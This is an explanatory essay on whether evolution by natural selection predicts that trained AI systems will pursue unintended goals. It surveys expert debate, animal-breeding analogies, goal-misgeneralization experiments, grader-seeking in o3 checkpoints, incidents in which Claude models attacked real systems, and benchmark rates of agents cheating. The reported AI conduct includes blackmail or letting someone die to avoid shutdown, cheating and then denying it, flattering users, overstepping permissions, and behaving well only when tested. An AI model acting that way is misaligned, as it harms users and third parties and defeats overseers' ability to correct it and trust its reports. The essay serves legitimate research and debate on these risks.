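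Sotala illustrates the role of fitness with an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths. In a population of 100, the pale version of a gene makes up 60 per cent of the copies. The breeder breeds from all the pale moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, which raises the pale version to 67.5 per cent in the next generation. The breeder is selecting for pale wings, and the fitness of each version, which can be calculated from these figures, measures how strong that selection is. It would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness.

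If natural selection works the same way as training, people should want the particular things it favoured, such as their children's survival, and mostly they do. A developer who trains a program to classify pictures rewards the same thing throughout. Sotala concludes that an AI should be more likely than a human to keep pursuing its original target.

Leo Gao, another AI researcher, replied under the essay that the moths' colour did not change direction at random, because each colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction therefore describe the target better than either colour does. He also pointed out that targets can move in machine learning. A program that learns the board game go by playing copies of itself may win early games with a trick that stops working once the copies learn to counter it.

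Gao's main point was that the mismatch argument requires only drives that stay the same while their consequences change, not a single target. He imagined an AI that had always wanted something strange and worthless to people. It would please people as long as they could switch it off, but the same want would lead it to act very differently once they couldn't.

Sotala accepted this version of the argument but rejected the claim that human history gives strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognizable. He thought the go example missed the difference he had in mind, because the program is always rewarded for winning, while selection on the bacteria reverses completely.

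A steady target is an advantage, but developers of general-purpose AI rarely have one. They reward helpful answers, refusals of dangerous requests and working computer code, and they change the mixture between versions. Even with a perfectly steady target, training cannot distinguish between two goals that always earn the same score, as with Hubinger and colleagues' agent that might seek doors or red things. So Sotala's objection only slightly weakens the middle conclusion. His evidence that people still care about their children, after an enormous increase in human power, counts somewhat against the strong one. Gao replies that people who care about children now have fewer of them, so a concern can persist while having less of its former effect.

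### Foresight and breeding

Natural selection could not discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that AI developers, by contrast, can penalize behaviour they don't want. They can also invent situations a system has not yet met, look inside it, and retrain it if they dislike what they find.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection is. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he imagines breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction. He thinks they would quite likely have both qualities across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

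The best-known experiment of this kind began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, and later Lyudmila Trut, bred silver foxes for tameness alone. They tested how each young fox reacted when a person offered it food and tried to touch it, and bred only the tamest, a small share of the foxes. They also limited the foxes' contact with people, so that differences in tameness would reflect inheritance more than upbringing. By the sixth generation, a few foxes whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs. Foxes that behaved this way made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation and 35 per cent of the twentieth, and by the end of the century they were a large majority.

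The foxes sought human company rather than just tolerating people to get food, so selecting for friendly behaviour seems to have produced something close to a wish for that company. This is good evidence that selection on behaviour can produce wants related to the breeder's aim. But it helped that foxes already have social feelings, towards their mothers and mates for example, that breeders could strengthen and redirect.

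The experiment also became famous for changes that Belyaev had not selected for, including floppy ears and patches of white fur. In 2019, Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the founding foxes to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had bred foxes for decades, and found that some of these features were older than the experiment. The foxes are therefore weaker evidence than many people think for the claim that selecting for one trait also produces unexpected changes in others.

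*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar case with dogs. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that AI developers are better placed than dog breeders, because breeders must wait for useful variation to appear by chance, while gradient descent adjusts every part of a network in response to each example.

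The essay also explains why dogs are not a wholly reassuring example. Dogs like people, but people did not breed them to want what is good for humanity. A dog that became far more intelligent than people might therefore use its abilities to build a world full of thriving dogs with ideal owners, and have no use for its original owners.

Breeders also select for what they measure, which may differ from what they want. Bulldogs were bred for flat faces, and many struggle to breathe. If a farmer breeds from the hen that lays the most eggs in each cage, that hen may be one that bullies the others. In the 1990s, William Muir instead chose hens by how well their whole family did when caged together, and yearly deaths fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent within a few generations. This shows that foresight can fix such a problem, but someone first had to notice that egg counts did not reveal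 the bullying.

Barnett and colleagues quote a more general argument from Yudkowsky and Soares against relying on testing. An AI too weak to kill everyone can be tested safely, but the tests show only how a weak AI behaves. Once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, every safeguard has to work the first time. Similarly, a breeder in Belyaev's experiment could see how a fox reacted to an outstretched hand, but not how it would treat people if it had power over them.

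Barnett and colleagues reply that the shift between the two stages need not be sudden. Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to have that sort of power for a long period. Developers would then see problems and correct them. This would help a great deal with visible faults, but less with an AI that behaved well because it understood that it was still weak.

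Christiano agrees that the last step allows no second try, but he thinks researchers can still learn from earlier trials, for example by studying deception in advance. His larger worry is that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. Foresight therefore weakens the middle conclusion considerably if developers use it. Whether it weakens the strong conclusion depends on how much they can learn from systems that are not yet dangerous.

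### Learning from human text

Most of what a language model knows comes from predicting text that people wrote. Developers train the model this way first, and then reward it for behaving as they want. Human evolution had no equivalent of the first stage, because our ancestors never learned from the writings of a being whose wishes they were supposed to fulfil.

Human brains evolved for millions of years before anyone had the idea of inclusive fitness, so natural selection could not have strengthened a desire for it. A language model, by contrast, can already define fitness, kindness or honesty when reward training begins. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that developers can therefore train it to act on these ideas. For example, a model that recognizes a user's delusion can learn to guide the user gently back to reality. The essay acknowledges that a model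 may understand an idea without acting on it, and that models sometimes encourage delusions because developers also train them to be pleasant.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs will have alien motives, and they list cases that they think fit this prediction. In test scenarios, models blackmailed people or let someone die to avoid being shut down. Others cheated on programming tasks or flattered their users, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argue against the prediction by pointing to the human origin of the training data. They say that people do all of these things, so the cases fit human motives better than alien ones, and that models rarely behave this way.

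They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. In their view, treating an AI's friendly behaviour as possible pretence is the same kind of mistake as believing that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is logically possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

One reader replied that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so an argument about them has to rely partly on logic. Another thought alien motives were a distraction, because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be disastrous. The biscuit example is also less helpful than it looks. We trust colleagues partly because we know a lot about what people are like, but the two sides disagree about what powerful AI systems are like.

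Critics who call the theory untestable are partly right. If an AI would behave well until it could seize power, its good behaviour before then is not evidence against the theory. But researchers can use small, harmless agents to test the claim that training for one thing can produce an agent that pursues another. The rival theory has a similar weakness, because people have done so many terrible things that "human motives" would fit almost any bad behaviour by an AI.

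Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that learning to predict people makes a model resemble them. In their supplement on evolved species, they point out that nobody has to be drunk to predict what a drunk person will say.

Even so, learning from people makes a model's failures easier to guess, and it gives trainers a concept of kindness that they can try to reinforce. Both points weaken the middle conclusion, though training on human text becomes less reassuring as a developer adds more reward training afterwards. It does little to weaken the strong conclusion, because the desire for power is a human trait, as kindness is.

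### Faster correction and faster change

Natural selection may need thousands of years to revise a drive, but a developer can revise an AI system in weeks or days. Barnett and colleagues say that language models became much easier to control between 2018 and 2025 because OpenAI released models, watched for problems and fixed those problems in later versions. They see no sign that the improvement depended on a single breakthrough.

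The model of a moving optimum shows how much this can help. In the earlier example with animals, selection closed about 1 per cent of the gap per generation, so the population stayed about 100 generations of change behind the optimum. If a developer updates an AI every month and each update closes half the gap between actual and ideal behaviour, the AI stays only two months of change behind.

But AI systems can also make the ideal change faster. People change what they ask for once they have a capable assistant, criminals look for ways around its safeguards, and other programs start to depend on it. If its popularity triples the monthly rate of change, the gap between the system and the ideal triples too. The animals in the simplest version of the model did not change their own ideal, although the herders who took up dairying did.

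Pope sees a particular risk in training new models on text written by earlier ones. He thinks the immediate effect of training a model to act in a certain way is fairly predictable, because the model becomes more likely to do similar things in similar situations. But over several rounds, small effects could add up and move an AI away from values people can accept. He considers this risk manageable but greater than that from changes to a network's design.

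Updates can also introduce harmful behavior as quickly as they remove it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because users could see it and the company could restore the old version. Neither would be true of an AI that hid its goals and resisted being changed.

Christiano also sees no reason why developers would train an AI at a low level of intelligence and then rely on it at a much higher one. They can keep training it as its abilities grow, so it need never face one drastic change. If this is right, rapid correction counts against the middle conclusion for faults that people can see. It counts against the strong conclusion only while people can still correct the system, which they could not do if that conclusion were true.

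### Goals that people write

Some programs don't learn their goals. A developer writes a score, and the program searches for the actions that maximize it. A route planner that minimizes journey time works this way. It has no learned goal that could differ from a training target, so even the weak conclusion does not apply to it.

The score can still be a poor measure of what its author wants. If the planner's score counts only time, the planner may send lorries past a school at the end of lessons. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is "the purpose which we really desire". A written score can fail in the same way as an inherited drive, because both are based on something that went along with the benefit under past conditions. Like the inherited estimate in Rayo and Robson's model, a written score doesn't change when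 conditions do.

A more powerful search can make an imperfect score more dangerous, depending on the kind of error. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. On average, half of any high score is then error. The best-scoring of 10 options has a score of about 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 options, the score is about 4.6 and the true value about 2.3. The wider search increases the overestimate, but it still gives the designer a better option.

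Suppose that one option in every 1,000, such as interfering with the instrument that measures success, has an enormous score but a terrible true value. A program that considers 10 random options has a 1 per cent chance of finding at least one of these, and a program that considers 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. Either program will choose such an option if it finds one. So ordinary mistakes in a score need not lead to disaster, but rare and extreme ones can, and they may go unnoticed until the program is good at searching.

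In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a program should treat its written score as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. A robot whose score covers only grass and dirt would then be cautious when it reached lava, instead of assuming lava was harmless. Christiano doubts that any fixed reward would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to pursue as hard as possible. He has more hope for rewards that become more sophisticated as the agent does.

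In many AI systems, people write the reward or choose the examples that define it. They may specify it badly, in which case an agent that pursued it perfectly could still do harm. Training may also produce an agent that pursues something else, even if the reward is perfect.

### AI systems that evolve

A separate claim is that AI systems will literally evolve by natural selection. Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants spread, and software can have all three. Developers release different models, build new ones from old ones, and make more copies of those that customers prefer.

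In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI systems have no reason to develop a human-like drive for dominance, because natural selection did not produce them. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks replied in 2023 that competition among companies and countries would subject AI systems to selection anyway, and would favour selfish ones. Even if training gave every new system exactly the goals its developer intended, the systems that spread most could still be those best at getting themselves copied.

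In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that selection becomes less like natural selection when intelligent agents direct it. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, the process is closer to domestication, and it can favour obedience and restraint even in a fiercely competitive market. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. A 2026 paper by the biologist Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also discusses the prospect of evolving AI.

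Customers' choices could favour undesirable traits in AI systems long before any system escaped human control. If people keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them, companies have a reason to copy it, although nobody set out to make a chatbot that flatters. Bulldog breeders made a similar mistake even though they knew every dog they bred.

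## What experiments on artificial agents show

Researchers can easily run experiments on artificial agents that would be impossible with people. They can give an agent a drive, measure how well it does, change one feature of its surroundings and measure again. Two November 2026 papers by Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University come closest to testing mismatch directly.

### A need the agent can reset

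Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, placed agents in small grid worlds and gave them three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. In the main task, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it earned a reward of nearly 1 for doing so quickly.

Each need is a number h between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step, and falls when the agent does the thing in question. The total drive is

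D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and the agent earns a reward equal to any fall in D and loses the same amount for any rise. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate rises and falls cancel out, so the needs pay D at the start minus D at the end. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and cannot go below zero. The agent can therefore never collect more than 0.75 from its needs, whatever it does.

Some researchers have proposed limits of this kind as a safeguard, since an agent can't gain much by gaming a reward that soon runs out. Metoyer tested this by adding an action that set all three needs to zero at once. Metoyer trained the agents with a standard method called PPO and repeated each condition many times, starting each run from different random numbers. Agents solved the main task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, but in only 2 with it. They solved a second task in all 20 runs without the action and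 in none with it.

The needs had been helpful before the reset was available. In one setting of the main task, agents that were rewarded only for reaching the goal solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Agents with needs as well solved it in all 20, but in only 1 of 20 if they could also reset those needs. Metoyer then charged the agents for each reset:

| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
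| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

The agents did badly even by their own reward, so the design of the reward may not be the only problem. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the main task and found that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on every one by resetting its needs once or twice and reaching the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

The agents also did not become anything like addicts. Their choices stayed close to random. When the needs grew slowly, they used the reset on only 6 to 10 per cent of steps, while an agent choosing at random would use it on 14 per cent. Metoyer suggests that agents acting almost at random already collected most of the 0.75, and that frequent small rewards for relief obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. No experiment has tested this explanation yet.

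Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. One was that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low to restore the task. Another was that agents in both tasks would keep dropping and picking up the key to relieve the same need. Many did so in the main task when the needs grew quickly, but agents in the second task soon stopped.

### Drives found by search

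A person designed those needs, whereas natural selection found ours by trying alternatives. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, therefore used a computer to search for good drives, as Singh and colleagues had done. Each candidate combined four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. For each event, three numbers determined how much the need mattered, how far the event relieved it and how fast it grew back.

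One search method loosely imitated evolution by producing new candidates near the best earlier ones, and the other drew candidates at random. Each method tried 120 candidates on two tasks. Metoyer then gave the winning candidates to new agents, with 20 seeds per condition, and added a task that neither search had used. The score is the average success rate throughout training, so it reflects both how quickly and how well the agents learn.

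| Reward added to the task's own | Key and door | Unlock and pick up | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Drives from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Drives from evolution-like search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Needs designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The searched drives clearly helped on the new task, so their usefulness wasn't limited to the tasks that had shaped them. But only 4 of the 20 runs with the best searched drives met the standard for solving the new task. The hand-designed needs did better, but Metoyer had specified which pickups and which door mattered for this task.

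Metoyer then retrained agents with those drives on the key-and-door task and gave half of them a free reset. The average score was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. The score with the reset is lower than the 0.286 of agents with no drives, although those agents used different seeds.

This experiment meets nearly all of Lloyd and colleagues' requirements for a mismatch claim. Metoyer knew exactly what the trait was, which environments had shaped it and how much it helped there, then changed one feature of the environment and measured the harm. The experiment lacks a tested explanation of why easy relief stops the agent from learning. The same reward worked well until the reset appeared, so the change in the environment caused the failure. The search could not have removed this weakness because no candidate encountered a reset. The result covers only one set of drives, one task and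 one learning method.

The reset also differs from most of the human examples. Sucralose triggers the taste for sugar through its usual cue, but the reset acts directly on the need, more like a drug that eliminates hunger.

Metoyer's agents started learning from scratch with the reset already available, and their inherited drives still failed them. An inherited reward can therefore cause problems even if the learner has only experienced the new environment. This is relevant to Pope's objection that people today did not learn in the Stone Age and so have not undergone a distribution shift. However, because the agents had learned nothing beforehand, the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that has already learned a goal will keep it when its surroundings change.

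In a simulation, designers can also do without fixed drives. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded simulated creatures directly for the survival and spread of their genes, including copies in relatives. In two simple worlds, these creatures learned to survive and reproduce better than creatures from a leading evolutionary algorithm. The reward could not diverge from fitness, but only because the simulation could calculate fitness and supply it as a signal, which no animal receives.

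### Agents that keep an old goal

In 2022, two groups of researchers trained agents in one setting and then moved them to another without further training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used a video game that rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal.

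An experiment by Rohin Shah and colleagues resembles the human appetite for sugar even more closely. Their agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters attacked it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. The training episodes were short, so monsters nearly always remained and shields were worth collecting. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the last monster was gone, when it should have been collecting apples.

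In both cases the researchers rewarded what they wanted, the coin or the apples, and the agents went wrong only when a feature that used to accompany success no longer did. In reward hacking, by contrast, an agent scores well without doing what its developers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for leaving little visible clutter, which might hide things under the table. That robot would fail even in the house where it was trained, so its failure is not a mismatch.

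The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. The two need different remedies, though grouping them may be convenient for someone who wants to prevent every kind of failure. A better score would fix the cleaning robot but not the agent that ran past the coin, which was already scored correctly and needed different experience.

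More varied experience during training often reduces this failure. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in a small share of training levels made the failure much less common, and Shah and colleagues' agents learned to switch to apples when their training episodes were longer. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues reproduced the problem in other small worlds and showed that it can persist if levels that distinguish the two goals are too rare. Concentrating training on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score helped, but did not always prevent it.

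Researchers can also look inside the agent. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in a maze. They identified parts that tracked the cheese's position, and could send the agent somewhere else by altering the activity in those parts. Engineers who can do this don't have to infer the agent's goal from its training alone.

Continued adaptation can also help. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, simulated a bacterium steered by a very simple controller. Controllers received no reward or score, but they lasted longer near food and therefore left more mutated copies. After 50 controller lifetimes, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the signal that showed where the food was. Populations that could no longer evolve followed the old rule and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food. In all three runs, populations that were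 still evolving reversed their response to the signal and did better than any constant push without sensing could have done.

This was purely a change of environment, because the food was as good as before and only the meaning of the cue had changed. Many other changes, such as a different food size or stronger motors, often left the old steering rule working well. The experiment had only three runs, so it can show that recovery is possible but not how reliable it is.

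### Siding with the grader

A large language model can learn a goal that no maze-running agent could have, because it can reason about how its work will be scored. Many developers use an automatic grader to score a model's answers during training. A model whose goal is to help will behave the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader gives high scores for helping.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of the company's leaders. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and that the company's leaders wanted the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences.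 If the model cares about the grader, both copies should follow the grader's supposed preference.

They applied this to versions saved at different points during the training of o3, an OpenAI model, in a run that aimed at greater abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. This is how often it broke the promise:

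| Version of the model | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. In a broader set of 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. The results changed comparatively little in a control where the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, so the later versions were not simply more easily swayed by documents.

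The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and it comes from a single training run. OpenAI's released models also receive safety training, which these versions did not. But Højmark and colleagues found further support in another model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model.

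The broken promises involve both a poor reward and a change in circumstances. The reward is faulty because the grader in the documents rewards something the leaders do not want. But the model's interest in graders developed earlier, in training, and the documents then changed its beliefs about what graders reward.

The result also matches the human case only partly. A model that seeks the grader's approval has a goal close to what its training selected for, whereas people did not evolve to seek fitness itself. This may be because a language model can easily form an idea of a grader, while our ancestors had no idea of fitness. The result supports the concern that training can produce unintended goals, but it is evidence against the idea that an agent will acquire an odd preference only loosely related to its score.

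More varied training may not help here. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores highly in every new situation, so training has nothing to correct.

### Which habits spread in training

Several recent works treat habits in a language model as biologists treat variants of a gene. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict what reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, will do to a model. Suppose a habit appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts at a task, and attempts with the habit score g more than attempts without it. They then score g(1 − π) above the average, and the others score gπ below it. Training strengthens or weakens each group in proportion to its size and its relative score. Each round of training therefore raises the log-odds of the habit,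 ln(π/(1 − π)), by about

2kgπ(1 − π),

where k is a constant that depends on the training method.

In the standard model of natural selection, the log-odds of a gene variant with a steady advantage rise at the same rate however rare the variant is. In reinforcement learning, a habit's log-odds rise more slowly when it is rare, because the model seldom tries it and so training seldom rewards it. According to the equation, a habit that starts in 1 in 1,000 attempts takes about nine times as long to reach half of all attempts as one that starts in 1 in 100. A gene variant with the same difference in starting frequency would take only about 50% longer. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect. It suggests that what a model learns from human text before reinforcement learning can matter a great deal, because it determines which habits have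 a head start.

The Beam team estimated the constant from one training run and then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79. The equation also correctly predicted that certain changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. This counts against the claim that the results of training are unpredictable in principle, at least for habits that developers can already see and measure.

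Varied training can also favor reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward. If a model trains equally on ten kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind is strengthened in a tenth of the rounds, but reward-seeking can be strengthened in all of them. In the simplified model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

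If real training works the same way, the varied training that worked for the agent chasing the coin removes narrow goals such as running to the right, but pleasing the grader is one of the goals most likely to remain. The trend in o3 is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later versions from one run, not runs with more and less varied training.

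### Discounting the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions presented the exercise as a simulation and said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence otherwise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model rated real harm as more likely but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission, the model went ahead much less often.

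This looks like a mismatch at first. When a security test says that everything is simulated, that is nearly always true, so a model loses nothing by ignoring signs to the contrary, but the same habit is dangerous when the statement is false. The environment certainly changed, since the tests were supposed to be sealed off and were not.

However, we lack evidence that training favoured the habit. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. Examples appeared in the reinforcement learning records, but they did not become more common during training, whereas we would expect them to if training had rewarded them. So the case has a changed environment and clear harm, but nobody has shown a link to an earlier benefit, and nobody knows whether a poor reward contributed.

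A mistaken belief also can't fully explain the behaviour. Even if a model is 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, carrying on is a bad choice when the harm in the real case would be more than 100 times as great as what is lost by stopping to check. The reasoning is the same as for the predator behind the tree. Anthropic treats this recklessness as a separate fault from the biased reasoning.

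In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two later models did so in about 30 per cent. The later models correctly said before acting that the recreation was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what these figures imply for real systems.

### When training carries over

Anthropic also found that adding more exercises in good conduct to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning in a test that was not part of the training. The pessimistic reading of the human analogy gives little reason to expect good behaviour to extend, as it did here, beyond the situations used in training.

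In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to follow instructions, using examples that were almost all in English. The model also became better at following instructions in other languages and at answering questions about code, although it sometimes replied in English to a question in another language. A model that had learned something narrower, such as following instructions only in English, would have scored nearly as well in training.

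Successes like these attract less attention than failures. Dharna and colleagues chose the 26 cases in their collection because the behaviour surprised researchers, so the collection can't show how often training goes wrong. Estimating that requires running the same tests on many models, and two organisations published results from such tests in 2026.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that it had given security tasks with clear rules. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five sometimes cheated, for example by searching the internet for answers, and that most would not admit it when asked. The Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告* by 茄子 (2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of attempts and reports that the institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers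 train a model, not only on how capable it is.

The differences were much larger in December, when the security company Gray Swan tested 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates also differ between models from the same company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 8.0 per cent for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon.

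Gray Swan counts several things as cheating, including tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent did what the instruction literally asked, so its failure is more like the cleaning robot's than a mismatch. Gray Swan's rates do not separate failures caused by a poor reward in training from those caused by an unfamiliar situation.

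These results show that training by reward does not inevitably produce frequent cheating. Every model in the comparison was trained with broadly similar methods, yet the highest rate of cheating was nearly 80 times the lowest. If developers can reach the low end of that range through their own choices, the argument from evolution is too general in its intermediate conclusion that trained goals will probably differ from intended ones.

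Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, so a low rate could mean only that they behave well when they expect someone to check. Højmark and colleagues describe an OpenAI model, gpt-5.5, that recognized the choice they posed between a grader and a user as a test, then gave the answer the user preferred. A test can distinguish such a model from one that would behave well anyway only if the model believes nobody is checking.
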